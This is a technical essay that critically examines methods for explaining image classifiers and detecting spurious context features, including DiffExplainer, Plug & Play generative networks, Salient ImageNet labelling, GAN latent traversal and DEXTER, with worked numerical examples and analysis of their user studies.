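Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to both soft and hard text prompts. Information about the classifier can affect the image only through the prompt, which they call an information bottleneck. Their method uses the activation to steer the denoising directly, without text. They developed it for features inside DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and not for class labels, so their results do not carry over directly to "bee" or "padlock", but their objection does. Flowers and wood grain are easy to express in a prompt, but a classifier may also rely on a particular watermark or a camera's colour cast. If no prompt reliably produces that cue,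 DiffExplainer will miss it, and if it generates the object instead, the class will look unbiased.

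## Why the GAN shows the bee and the text-to-image model shows the flower

When searching for images that CaffeNet would label "bee", the 2016 method produced bees and DiffExplainer produced flowers. Pennisi and colleagues attribute the difference to the generators. The 2016 generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, so in their view its images reflect that dataset "rather than the features used to classify". It would produce a bee even if flowers were enough for CaffeNet to assign the label. A text-to-image model is trained on a much wider range of pictures, including many flowers without bees, so the search can produce flowers alone.

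This could mean that the 2016 generator cannot draw a flower without a bee, or only that it usually adds one. Such a tendency matters only for some kinds of search.

### The generator's share and the classifier's share

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, describe searches of this kind with Bayes' rule:

p(image | class) = p(image) × p(class | image) / p(class)

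Here p(image) is how common an image is overall, which the generator approximates. The classifier supplies p(class | image), its softmax probability for the class. Since p(class) is the same for every image, p(image | class) is proportional to p(class | image) × p(image). An image can therefore appear often because the classifier gives the class a high probability or because the generator produces many images like it.

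Their method produces images from this distribution in small steps:

new x = x + ε1 · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε2 · ∂log p(class | x)/∂x + noise of size ε3

The first term makes the image more typical of images in general, the second raises the class probability, and the noise stops the search from settling on a single image. Nobody can calculate p(x) directly for photographs, but a network trained to remove noise approximates its gradient well. The difference between the cleaned-up image and the original points towards more probable images.

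Older methods are special cases of this formula. With only the second term, the search produces static. The 2016 method updates the generator's input code instead of the pixels. It adds no noise, and its first term weakly pulls the code towards zero.

### A million pictures, some with sleds

The figures in this example are invented. Two generators each produce a million images without guidance from a classifier. The narrow generator was trained on photographs collected for the objects they show, and the broad one on all sorts of pictures. The last two columns give the "dog sled" probability from two classifiers, and both classifiers assign zero to every image not listed.

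| Image | Narrow generator | Broad generator | Biased classifier | Careful classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sled in a snow scene | 900 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Snow scene, no sled | 300 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Sled, no snow scene | 30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Multiplying each count by the biased classifier's probability gives 855, 240 and 9 for the narrow generator, so the sled is missing from 240 of 1,104 samples, or about 22%. With the same classifier, the products for the broad generator are 9.5, 1,600 and 0.3, so about 99% of the samples have no sled.

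The narrow generator makes the bias harder to notice but does not hide it completely. Anyone who looks at one sample will probably see a sled and suspect nothing, but a set of nine samples has about an 89% chance of including at least one without a sled.

The careful classifier recognises sleds and almost ignores the snow. With the broad generator, its products are 9.5, 40 and 0.9, so about 79% of the samples still lack a sled. The broad generator produces so many empty snow scenes that they make up most of the samples, even though the classifier gives each one a probability of only 2%. Someone who only counted missing sleds would wrongly conclude that this classifier relies on snow.

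The number of class-absent images is therefore hard to interpret without the classifier's confidence in each one. A confidence cutoff of 0.5 would remove all of the careful classifier's sled-free images but none of the biased classifier's. Nguyen and colleagues discarded samples with a class probability below 0.97 when showing the variety of their volcano images.

### Sampling and maximising

Activation maximisation usually searches for the highest-scoring image, not a representative sample. For the biased classifier, a perfect maximiser would return the sled in the snow scene, which scores 0.95, with either generator. The result depends on whether the generator can produce that image at all, not on how often it does.

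Many methods lie between sampling and maximising. Multiplying the class term in the step formula by k has the same effect as raising p(class | image) to the power k. The table shows the share of samples without a sled in the invented example.

| Classifier and generator | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, narrow | 22% | 19% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Biased, broad | 99% | 99% | 97% | under 0.1% |
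| Careful, narrow | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Careful, broad | 79% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With the broad generator, a moderate k distinguishes the two classifiers well. A very large k hides the bias again, because even a small advantage for the sled then outweighs everything else. In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues set ε2 to 1 and ε1 to 0.00001 and added almost no noise, because this gave better images. With these settings, their procedure probably behaves much more like a maximiser than the sampler it is in theory.

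If a perfect maximiser returns an image without the object, the cue must score at least as high as any image the generator can draw with the object in it. Real searches are imperfect and may never have reached the object. Nguyen and colleagues met a similar problem in 2016 when they tried to maximise the sum of two class scores and one class often dominated. If "bell pepper" was easier to activate than "candle", for instance, the image would show a pepper and no candles, although candles would have raised the total.

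DiffExplainer is also a maximiser, but it chooses a prompt by the average loss over many images. This gives another reason the object can go missing, which is that the generator draws it unreliably. Suppose that one prompt always gives an empty snow scene, which the biased classifier labels "dog sled" with a probability of 0.80. Another prompt gives a good sled in the snow four times out of five, with a probability of 0.95, and a garbled sled otherwise, with a probability of 0.10. The average losses are about 0.22 and 0.50, so the search selects the empty scene even though the image with the highest probability has a sled in it.

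### Could the 2016 generator draw a flower?

The 2016 method did little more than maximise the classifier's score, so what the generator tends to produce matters less than what it can produce. The generator alone would explain the bee only if it could not produce flowers without one. That seems unlikely, because the same method's "cardoon" images were close-ups of a plant in flower.

The bee can be explained without any such limit on the generator. If CaffeNet counts both bees and flowers as evidence, adding a bee to a flower still raises the raw score that the 2016 search maximised, but hardly lowers DiffExplainer's loss. Both results could then come from the same classifier, one that accepts either a bee or a flower, and the bee in the 2016 image would not show that CaffeNet needs a bee.

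The tests from 2016 are also evidence against a strict limit on what the generator can draw. It produced ocean scenes for "swimming trunks", and ballrooms and picnic areas for a scene classifier, so it could draw surroundings when the classifier favoured them. Nguyen and colleagues also searched for images that matched two classes at once, adding a penalty to keep the two scores similar. For "scuba diver" and "brambling", the result was a finch under water, a combination that few of the generator's training photographs can have included.

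None of these tests removed an object from its usual surroundings to see whether the generator would put it back. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning model in the follow-up, they could not get good images of people or giraffes, which are not among the generator's training categories. They suggest other possible causes, such as conflicting gradients from the 10 to 15 words of a caption, but the generator may well be unable to produce a context cue that is rare in ImageNet. The explanation by Pennisi and colleagues is more plausible for such a cue than for flowers.

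### What else changed between the two methods

The methods differ in the loss, the generator's training data, and what they search. The 2016 method adjusts a code from CaffeNet, only two layers away from the class scores, while DiffExplainer adjusts a prompt for CLIP's text encoder, which has no connection to CaffeNet.

The 2016 search may therefore find the bee simply because its route is shorter. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) uses the same family of generators to probe neurons without gradients. It raises the possibility that a neuron's response changes almost linearly with the code because these generators share features with the networks under study. That would make the best images unusually easy to find. The paper leaves open whether generators that don't share these features, such as BigGAN, would work as well.

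The two methods are also eight years apart, and image generators improved a great deal in that time. Sharper images of flowers could get a higher "bee" probability even if the range of the training data made no difference. The 2016 researchers chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images. If they preferred a recognisable bee to a vague patch of petals, that choice favoured images with the object in them.

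Replacing the ImageNet generator with a text-to-image model exchanges one set of correlations for a larger and less well-known set. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) describes text-to-image models that add things that are not in the prompt, such as a rider who keeps appearing when the prompt is "a horse". It distinguishes this from object neglect, where the model leaves out something that is in the prompt. According to *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025), diffusion models often fail when a prompt combines things that conflict with the correlations in their training data. Such a model might therefore fail to produce a dog sled on a lawn.

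### The comparison that would settle it

The comparison between DiffExplainer and the 2016 method changes all these things at once. A controlled version would use two diffusion models of the same design, one trained on ImageNet photographs with added captions and the other on a broad collection. The search for CaffeNet's "bee" would use the same prompt length, loss, number of steps and random seeds for both. If the ImageNet model produced bees and the broad one produced flowers, the training data would be the likely cause. If both produced flowers, the cause would have to be the loss or the search.

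The second half of the experiment would keep the broad generator and change the classifier. One classifier would learn "bee" from the usual photographs, and another would learn it from photographs in which bees and flowers occur independently. If the generator produced flowers for the first classifier and bees for the second, that would show that the flowers come from the classifier's training.

Pennisi and colleagues did part of this with faces. They trained a network to judge age, using photographs selected so that each age range contained one ethnicity, such as Black faces for ages 10 to 19 and East Asian faces for 20 to 29. The images from DiffExplainer showed this pattern, which the researchers knew was the right answer because they had planted the bias. The other part would be to train a network on a balanced selection, to check that the diffusion model does not link ages and ethnicities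 by itself.

For the bees, even a check that takes much less work would help. Running CaffeNet on both sets of images would give the raw score and probability for each image. If the bee images had much higher raw scores but both sets had probabilities near one, the difference in loss would be enough to explain the results.

### Finding biases by moving through a GAN

A narrow generator can be an advantage if the test does not depend on the object going missing. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, start from a random latent code and move along a straight line through the GAN's latent space. The generator turns points on the line into a row of images that change gradually, for example from dark fur to light. The classifier then gives each image a probability P for the target class. The search adjusts the direction of the line to make the average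 change between neighbouring images as large as possible:

average change = (|P(2) − P(1)| + |P(3) − P(2)| + … + |P(N) − P(N−1)|) / (N − 1)

The easiest way to change a gender classifier's output is to turn the man in an image into a woman, which would reveal nothing about bias. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty that keeps the direction away from the target attribute and any known biases.

The generators for objects and scenes had each learned from a single category, so the penalty was unnecessary. A generator trained only on cats draws a cat every time, so any change in the "cat" probability has to come from something other than the cat's presence. An ImageNet classifier's confidence in "cat" varied with the shade of the fur. For scenes, the confidence of a classifier trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, varied for "tower" with whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower.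 In the images of bridges, the attribute was buildings in the background, which is a context cue. This method measures how much a cue matters when the object is present. Showing that buildings alone would produce the label "bridge" would take an image without a bridge.

Li and Xu acknowledge that the search can find only attributes covered by the generator's training data. They do not expect this to be a serious problem if users can train the generator on the classifier's own data or on a larger and more diverse collection. To test the first option, they used variational autoencoders, another type of generator, and pictures of toys. They trained the classifiers on skewed data in which, for example, 90% of the images with one value of the target attribute shared the same value of a second attribute. They then trained the generators either on balanced data or on data with the same skew.

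They measured how closely the direction the method found matched the direction of the planted bias, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The match averaged 0.23 with balanced generators and 0.24 with skewed ones, and they conclude that the method still works. But a random direction in the experiment's ten-dimensional latent space would average about 0.26. On these figures, the toy experiment establishes only that the method stayed further from the target attribute than a random direction would, with averages of 0.10 and 0.13.

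Their experiment with faces is more informative. It varies the generator while keeping the search the same. They combined two gender classifiers with two StyleGANs, which are GANs that produce realistic faces. The training data came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, or its high-quality version, CelebA-HQ, and from FFHQ, another face collection. The latent space had 512 dimensions, so a random direction would average about 0.04.

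| Classifier trained on | Generator trained on | Match with the reference bias |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA-HQ | 0.07 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 0.05 |
| FFHQ | FFHQ | 0.06 |
| FFHQ | CelebA-HQ | 0.28 |

For the FFHQ classifier, the match was far better with a generator trained on CelebA-HQ. Li and Xu suspect that the biased attribute and gender are less closely correlated in that collection, which makes them easier to separate. This fits the idea that a generator trained on the classifier's own data can obscure a bias. But for the CelebA classifier, changing the generator made the match slightly worse. The true biases of these classifiers are also unknown. Li and Xu chose the reference by varying age, smile, glasses and pose in generated faces and keeping whichever changed the classifier's output most, so the reference depends partly on the generator.

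## Deciding automatically whether the object is missing

In the examples so far, a person looked at the generated images and noticed that the sled, the bee or the padlock was missing. Doing this for all of ImageNet would take a long time, since its 1,000 classes already give 50,000 images with five features per class and ten images per feature. Pennisi and colleagues therefore used two other networks to look for the object. They checked the results against labels people had given the same features for *Salient ImageNet*.

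### How people labelled the features

Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi, who created Salient ImageNet at the University of Maryland, wanted to find spurious features without having to guess in advance what they might be. They used an adversarially robust ResNet-50, because the features of such a network often correspond to something a person can recognise. It has 2,048 of them, too many to inspect for every class, so they ranked them by how much each one adds to the class score on average:

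importance(k,j) = w(k,j) · mean of φ(j)

A feature's importance for class k is its weight multiplied by its mean value over the training images that the network assigns to class k. A feature with a weight of 0.5 and a mean value of 2 has an importance of 1, while one with a weight of 3 and a mean value of 0.1 has an importance of only 0.3. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important features for each class. An earlier method looked for features that correlated with the network's mistakes, but that misses any cue that leads the network to the right answer.

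Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each feature. Of the images that the network assigned to the class, they saw the five in which the feature was strongest, each with a heatmap and a feature attack. To make each heatmap, the researchers took the coarse grid of values that the network computes for a feature before averaging them, enlarged it to the size of the image and coloured the strongest regions red.

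A feature attack applies activation maximisation to a single feature, starting from a photograph and running for 25 steps with a limit on the total change. This makes whatever the feature responds to more prominent. In one photograph, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack showed that the feature responded to the wires. A feature attack is unlikely to produce a class-absent image because the starting photograph usually already shows the object.

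The workers judged whether the feature's focus was on the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three of the five chose either of the last two options, the feature counted as spurious. In a first version of the study, the researchers defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs, so the researchers changed the definition to anything that is not part of the object.

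The first labels covered 232 classes with five features each, and 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious. More of these ranked fourth or fifth than higher, so a longer list would probably have included others. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found 15 in which all five features were spurious.

The labels depend mostly on the heatmaps. Workers were told to use the feature attack only if the red region covered several things, and in their written reasons they used the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times. Neuhaus and colleagues found that a class's top five features often respond to mostly the same photographs. None of the five features for "hummingbird" revealed the bird feeder that their own method found.

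Singla and Feizi tested how much the labelled cues matter to a classifier by adding noise to the regions in the heatmaps. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the images of "drake", a male duck. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. This shows that the network uses the water when a duck is present, but it does not show that the network would label an image of water without a duck as "drake".

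### A rule for generated images

DiffExplainer's automatic rule starts from the same five features. For each one, Pennisi and colleagues run the prompt search described earlier with an extra term for the feature:

minimise over t: E(z) [ −log P(c; x) − φ(j; x) ]

Here φ(j; x) is the value of feature j in the generated image x. The goal of the search is therefore a prompt whose images get a high probability for the class and activate the feature strongly.

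The class probability is needed because one feature can contribute to many classes. *Core Risk Minimization* gives the example of a feature that probably responds to mountains. Workers judged it spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano" and "valley". Maximising this feature alone might produce an ordinary mountain. A volcano detector would then find nothing, and the rule would wrongly count the feature as spurious for "volcano". Maximising the class probability as well pushes the search towards a volcano.

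Once the search has found a prompt, the rule works as follows:

1. The diffusion model generates ten images from the prompt.
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a text prompt, draws boxes around anything in the image that matches the class name.
3. The Segment Anything Model, or SAM, marks the pixels that belong to the object in each box.
4. The rule computes the object's share of the pixels in each image and averages it over the ten images.
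5. If the average is below a threshold δ, the feature counts as spurious. Otherwise it counts as core.

The rule does not check the classifier's class probability for the finished images. If the search produces an image that activates the feature strongly but has a low probability for the class, the object may well be missing, and the rule still counts the feature as spurious. Requiring a minimum class probability for each image would fix this with almost no extra computation, because the search already computes that probability.

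### What the detector can miss

The average share of pixels depends on both how often the object appears and how large it is. Suppose the threshold δ is 5%. If one image in ten shows a bee that fills 60% of the picture and the other nine show only flowers, the average is 6% and the feature counts as core. If all ten images show a bee that covers 2% of the picture, the feature counts as spurious, although the object is never missing.

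Thin objects have this problem even when they are in full view. A flagpole as tall as the picture but only a fiftieth of its width covers just 2% of the pixels. A matchstick is smaller still, and *Core Risk Minimization* shows a photograph in which most of the match is outside the frame and only the flame is easy to see. A single threshold won't work well for both cats and matchsticks. Counting the images in which the detector finds the object at all would work better for small objects, but would rely more on the detector's accuracy.

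A core feature may also produce an image of only part of the object, such as the ostrich's legs. The detector might draw a box around the legs or find no ostrich. If it finds none, the rule counts the legs as a context cue, even though they are part of the bird.

Bad images add to the errors. A person would discard the unclear pictures from a search that got stuck, but a detector finds no padlock in them, and the rule counts this as a sign of bias. The detector could also miss a padlock drawn with its shackle in the wrong place, which would be counted the same way.

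The detector can also find things that aren't there. It was trained on photographs and text in which bees and flowers often occur together, so it may mark a flower when prompted for a bee, and the rule would then miss the bias it is meant to find. Class names also cause problems. ImageNet has two classes named "maillot", as Neuhaus and colleagues point out, and for "lakeside" it is hard to say which pixels are the object.

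People could measure most of these errors by checking a few hundred of the generated images by hand. The detector's error rate on these images could differ from its error rate on photographs.

### The test on ninety classes

Pennisi and colleagues tested the rule on 90 classes from Salient ImageNet. They chose 15 classes with no spurious features among the top five, 15 with one, and so on up to 15 with five. Only 15 classes had all five features labelled spurious, so the last group must contain all of them. One is "dog sled", whose features Carnemolla and colleagues later re-examined.

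The rule matched the human labels on more than 80% of the features for animate classes, both in classes with no spurious features and in classes with five. Agreement was also high for inanimate classes. Agreement fell to about 50% for the 60 classes with a mixture of core and spurious features.

Because of how the researchers chose the classes, exactly half of the 300 labels in the mixed classes are "spurious". A coin toss would agree with about 50% of the labels. The table compares the reported results with three trivial rules.

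| Rule | No spurious features | One to four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "core" | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin for each feature | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give all five features the class's majority label | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| DiffExplainer's rule | High; over 80% if animate | About 50% | High; over 80% if animate |

The rule succeeds on the classes at either end, and no fixed answer could do well on both. But a method that only detected whether a class as a whole depends on context would do just as well there, so these results don't show that the rule can tell one feature of a class from another. The figure for animate classes with five spurious features may also depend on very few classes. At most 11 classes in this group are animate, since "space bar", "miniskirt", "seat belt" and "dog sled" are in it too.

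The mixed classes are where the rule would have to separate the features, and its overall agreement there is no better than chance.

### Faulty labels or a faulty rule?

Pennisi and colleagues blame the human labels, because the workers judged heatmaps and feature attacks on individual photographs, which may highlight several things at once, while DiffExplainer generates new images that show what the feature responds to in general. Their explanation has some support. The heatmaps are coarse, and workers hardly ever mentioned the feature attacks, which were meant to clarify difficult cases. In a second study, other workers checked whether the heatmaps for a feature kept highlighting the same thing across more photographs. They confirmed this for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones.

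Labelling errors would also tend to collect in the mixed classes. If workers mislabel one feature of a class with only core features, that class moves from the group with no spurious features to the group with one.

But these labelling errors would have to be very common to explain the result. If the rule were always right, 50% agreement would mean that half of the labels in the mixed classes were wrong. Even if all five features in every mixed class were really of the same kind, and the workers had mislabelled only the minority, a perfect rule would still agree with 70% of the labels.

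Another possible explanation is the search objective. Pennisi and colleagues expect the object to be missing for every spurious feature, but that is reasonable only for harmful ones, and the workers judged only whether the heatmap was on the object. Suppose a feature responds to rocks, which support the label "marmot" but aren't enough for it. The search then has to add something else to reach a high probability. In a mixed class, the classifier also has strong core features, so the obvious addition is a marmot. The detector then finds the animal, and the rule counts the rock feature as core. In a class whose five strongest features are all spurious, the search can add more context instead.

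The search can add a marmot even when rocks alone are enough for the classifier to predict "marmot". Suppose that a picture of rocks has a marmot probability of 60% and a rock feature value of 3.0, while a picture of a small marmot on rocks has 99% and 2.6. The objective is −2.49 for the first picture and −2.59 for the second, so the search picks the second, which has the lower objective. If the rocks alone had a probability of 70%, their objective would be −2.64 and the search would leave the marmot out. The rule would give opposite answers in these two cases, although the classifier labels the bare rocks "marmot" in both.

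For two of the marmot class's five features, the heatmaps highlight rocky ground, and DiffExplainer generated rocks. For the other three, it generated the features of the animal that the heatmaps highlight. So the search can separate the features of a mixed class, but Pennisi and colleagues chose this class as an example of agreement, and they show others where the images and labels disagree.

The rule's failure on mixed classes therefore seems more likely to be the main cause, with some contribution from bad labels. The generated images for the disputed features would help to distinguish the two. If the images for a rock feature show a marmot on rocks, the problem is the objective. If they show bare rocks and the rule still counts the feature as core, the detector is wrong. Bad labels are the likely cause only if rechecking the heatmaps also contradicts them.

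### What the students rated

Pennisi and colleagues ran a user study with 100 master's and PhD students in computer science to support their view of the labels. The students saw real photographs with a highlighted region and rated how closely an explanation image resembled that region, from 1 (no resemblance) to 5 (strong resemblance). DiffExplainer's images scored 3.08 on average and feature attacks scored 2.40. The difference is statistically significant, but 3.08 is only about the middle of the scale.

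The study measured how closely images resembled the highlighted regions, not whether they correctly show what the classifier uses. The researchers highlighted those regions with the same kind of heatmap that they consider too ambiguous for labeling features. If a heatmap covers both a cougar and wires, a sharp picture of a cougar could get a high rating even though the feature responds to the wires. Diffusion models also produce realistic pictures, while feature attacks distort photographs, and this difference alone could make the diffusion images look more like parts of a photograph.

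The students' preference for DiffExplainer's images over feature attacks also has little bearing on the disputed labels, because the workers who made those labels had relied mainly on heatmaps.

In another part of the study, the students described whether the images for each of the five features contained the object, its parts, its shape, its texture or its context. The images mainly contained context for most classes with five spurious features, and most often contained the whole object for classes with none. This is better evidence for the method because people judged the images instead of a detector. But the reported results cover only the two groups in which the automatic rule had already done well. Answers to the same questions about the mixed classes would have been more useful.

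### Faces with a planted answer

With ImageNet, nobody knows for certain which cues the classifier learned. The face experiment avoids this problem because the researchers created the link between age and ethnicity themselves. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from the FairFace dataset. Besides the two pairs already described, they matched people in their thirties with Latino-Hispanic, those in their forties with Middle Eastern, those in their fifties with Southeast Asian and those in their sixties with White.

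DiffExplainer's images showed signs of age as well as the planted ethnicities. Heatmaps would probably not have revealed the link between the two, because a heatmap on a face would look the same whether the network was using wrinkles or ethnicity. Singla and Feizi warn that their own method may miss cues such as gender or race, because these don't occupy a separate region of the image.

The automatic rule would not have helped either, since every image contains a face. Someone had to look at the images and recognise the pattern, which Pennisi and colleagues report without counting how many images matched it. They also made the bias as strong as possible. In ordinary photographs, a cue accompanies only some examples of a class, so a search that finds a perfect correlation may miss a weaker one. Repeating the experiment with 90%, 70% and 50% of each age range from one ethnicity would show how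 strong a bias has to be before it appears in the generated images.

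## DEXTER: putting the cue into words

DiffExplainer's hard prompt for "bee" was a single example of a search that produces words, rather than images a person has to describe. DEXTER, released by Carnemolla and colleagues in October 2025, is built entirely around such a search. It fills in the blanks in a sentence like "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", and a diffusion model generates images from the result. Another model can then caption the images and write a report on what the classifier seems to use.

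### Filling in the blanks

The words come from BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words in a sentence. On its own, BERT would fill each blank with the most likely word in ordinary text. DEXTER therefore changes BERT's predictions by putting a learnable vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence. The search adjusts only this vector. Unlike DiffExplainer's soft prompt, the vector never reaches the image generator and only influences the choice of words.

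For each blank, BERT scores each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary, and the Gumbel-softmax picks one. According to *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the scores and picking the token with the highest total selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. If "flower" has a probability of 88% and "sled" 12%, about one prompt in eight will contain "sled", so the search keeps trying alternatives.

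To get a gradient through this choice, DEXTER seems to use the straight-through estimator, which *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes. The estimator passes a single word forward to make the image but calculates the gradient as if it had passed a weighted mixture of words, so the gradient is only approximate. A lower temperature reduces the systematic error but makes the gradient vary more from one draw to the next. DEXTER leaves the temperature at 1.

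The image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, uses CLIP's text encoder, and CLIP's vocabulary only partly overlaps with BERT's. A table of zeros and ones maps each BERT token to the matching CLIP token. Tokens without a match map to a row of zeros and make the prompt meaningless, which steers the search away from them.

Stable Diffusion then generates one image in four denoising steps, and the classifier computes the probability of the target class. The loss is the same as DiffExplainer's, so an image that shows only the cue can again end the search.

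### Why the search needed a second loss

To reach the learnable vector, the gradient had to pass back through the classifier, the diffusion model, the text encoder and BERT. In early experiments, it was so small by then that the search was slow or failed. Carnemolla and colleagues added a second loss whose gradient passes only through BERT. For each blank, DEXTER stores a target word y and adds the penalty −log s(y), where s(y) is BERT's current probability for y.

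In their slides, Carnemolla and colleagues show how this works for "bee". The target starts as a random word, "human". BERT outputs "flower", Stable Diffusion generates an image of one, and the classifier predicts "bee". If the class loss is lower than the best so far, "flower" replaces "human" as the target, and the penalty then pushes BERT towards "flower" until another word achieves a lower loss. DEXTER compares words by their average loss over all the times it has tried them, so a single image with an unusually low loss does not decide the target.

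When the search has several blanks but only one target class, every blank gets the same class loss, so a useless word can become a target because it happened to appear in the same prompts as "snow". Averaging makes this less likely, but a word in the final prompt still may not affect the classifier.

Carnemolla and colleagues measured the second loss's contribution by running the search with and without it, using either one blank or six. They used the same 30 ImageNet classes as in their test of DiffExplainer's captions. In 15 of these classes, all five labelled features are spurious, and in the other 15, all five are core. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100 per class, that an adversarially robust ResNet-50 assigned to the target class.

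| Search | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| One blank, class loss only | 11 | 36 |
| One blank, both losses | 34 | 54 |
| Six blanks, class loss only | 16 | 8 |
| Six blanks, both losses | 63 | 88 |

Six blanks helped a lot, but only with the second loss. With one blank, even the full method did worse than typing the class name. Some class names, such as "bulletproof vest", are more than one word, so a single blank can't reproduce them.

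Making the learnable part larger did not help either. On eight classes, a single vector averaged 88 successes out of 100, while three, five and ten vectors averaged 60, 74 and 45.

### Five features of a dog sled

The researchers also applied DEXTER to the five strongest features for "dog sled" in the robust ResNet-50. The search had one blank and ran for 2,000 steps per feature. None of the features showed a sled. This agrees with the Salient ImageNet labels and is useful confirmation because DEXTER generated new images instead of relying on heatmaps.

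However, any of the network's other features could still respond to the sled, and the images don't show that dogs or snow alone are enough to produce the label "dog sled".

The classifier correctly labeled 98 of 100 images generated from the plain prompt "a picture of a dogsled". These images probably show dogs and snow along with the sled, so the result is consistent with the finding about the features.

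### Does the class name work as well?

Carnemolla and colleagues' test of DiffExplainer's captions also included DEXTER's six-blank prompts and descriptions by ChatGPT. The figures are again successes out of 100, with the standard deviation across classes in brackets.

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43 (39) | 86 (24) |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41 (41) | 79 (34) |
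| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33 (41) | 48 (45) |
| DEXTER | 63 (31) | 88 (15) |

The DiffExplainer row tests only the captions, not the soft prompts themselves.

The 43% average for the class name suggests that drawing the named object is often not enough for the classifier to recognise it. Results varied widely by class. "Patio" succeeded 100 times out of 100 and "baseball player" 98 times, while "howler monkey", "puck" and "balance beam" never succeeded. One explanation is that the classifier also needs the object's usual surroundings, such as a hockey rink for a puck.

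But Stable Diffusion may have drawn the object badly, or drawn something else. "Puck" is also a character in Shakespeare, and "space bar" could mean a place to drink. "Magnetic compass" succeeded only 6 times although all five of its labelled features are core, so a class can score low without depending on context. Someone would have to count how many of the failed images show a recognisable object. Even then, the failures would show only that the context is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

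On spurious classes, DEXTER's prompts score 20 points higher than the class name. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about 13 points, so chance could explain it. Comparing the scores class by class would be more sensitive. A separate check of the image generator's stability gives DEXTER's scores for four of the spurious classes. "Miniskirt" rose from 19 with the class name to 97 with DEXTER's prompt, and "ski" from 56 to 79. "Patio" stayed at 100, and "volleyball" fell from 66 to 55.

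Some gain is expected, because DEXTER chose its words to raise this classifier's score on images from this generator. The test also counts labels without checking whether the object is in the image. Workers had judged all five features of the "patio" class spurious, but in one search DEXTER's target word moved from "head" through "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio" itself. A high score for a DEXTER prompt is therefore evidence of a harmful spurious feature only if the object is absent from the images.

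### Bird classes described by their backgrounds

The clearest example of DEXTER naming a cue comes from Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Carnemolla and colleagues ran the one-blank search four times for each class of a classifier trained on these images, each time excluding the words already found. The search returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for "landbird", and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for "waterbird".

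None of these words names a bird, and all match the planted bias. But the classifier has only two labels, so it must assign one even to a picture without a bird. Labelling a picture of an empty sea "waterbird" is therefore weaker evidence of bias than labelling a picture of flowers "bee" when there are 1,000 classes to choose from.

For a classifier that detects blond hair in CelebA photographs, DEXTER's words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". Few of the blond people in CelebA are men, so "woman" and "girl" reflect a real imbalance, but "person" and "head" do not. Someone who did not already know about the imbalance would have to decide which words to take seriously.

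The researchers then used the Waterbirds words to improve the classifier. CLIP measured how well each training image matched the words for each class, which separated birds on their usual background from birds on the other background. They then retrained the classifier with a method that focuses on the group with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy on that group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.5%, about the same as the 89.9% with the true group labels. Unlike finding the words, this stage required training images.

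### The user study

One hundred workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer. Each worker judged 15 generated images, each shown next to a real photograph with a highlighted region. They chose the kind of similarity they saw, such as shape, colour, texture, meaning or context, or answered "none".

DEXTER's images more often resembled the region in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's in shape, colour or texture. Participants chose "None" less often for DEXTER. These results fit the methods' designs, since a real word usually produces a recognisable thing, while a soft prompt can produce a pattern that has no name. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the chi-square test assumes independent answers. Answers from the same person are probably not independent, so the p-value overstates the evidence. As in the earlier study with students,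 participants judged resemblance to a heatmap, which can be ambiguous.

### Written reports on two face classifiers

To test DEXTER on a known bias, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell faces of people aged 20 to 29 from faces of people aged 50 to 59. They trained one on a balanced selection of FairFace photographs and the other on a selection with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. For each class, DEXTER generated 50 images that the classifier assigned to that class. ChatGPT-4o mini captioned every image, and a second instance of the same model wrote a report from the captions, which had to end with a verdict on whether the class was biased.

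The verdicts roughly matched the training data. The biased classifier's report for the older class mentioned a "predominance of female subjects". Its report for the younger class mentioned only a "slight focus" on men, after skin tone and facial features, which the researchers had not manipulated. The biases in skin tone and facial features could come from the classifier, from the faces that Stable Diffusion tends to draw, or from ChatGPT's usual answers to questions about bias. The reports for the balanced classifier found no significant bias in either class, though the one for the older class noted many serious expressions.

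The report on the biased classifier's older class also said that most of the people looked young. If the classifier labelled images of young women "50 to 59", those images would be equivalent to class-absent images, because gender would have been enough for the label without signs of age. Asking people to estimate the ages in those 50 images without seeing the labels would settle this.

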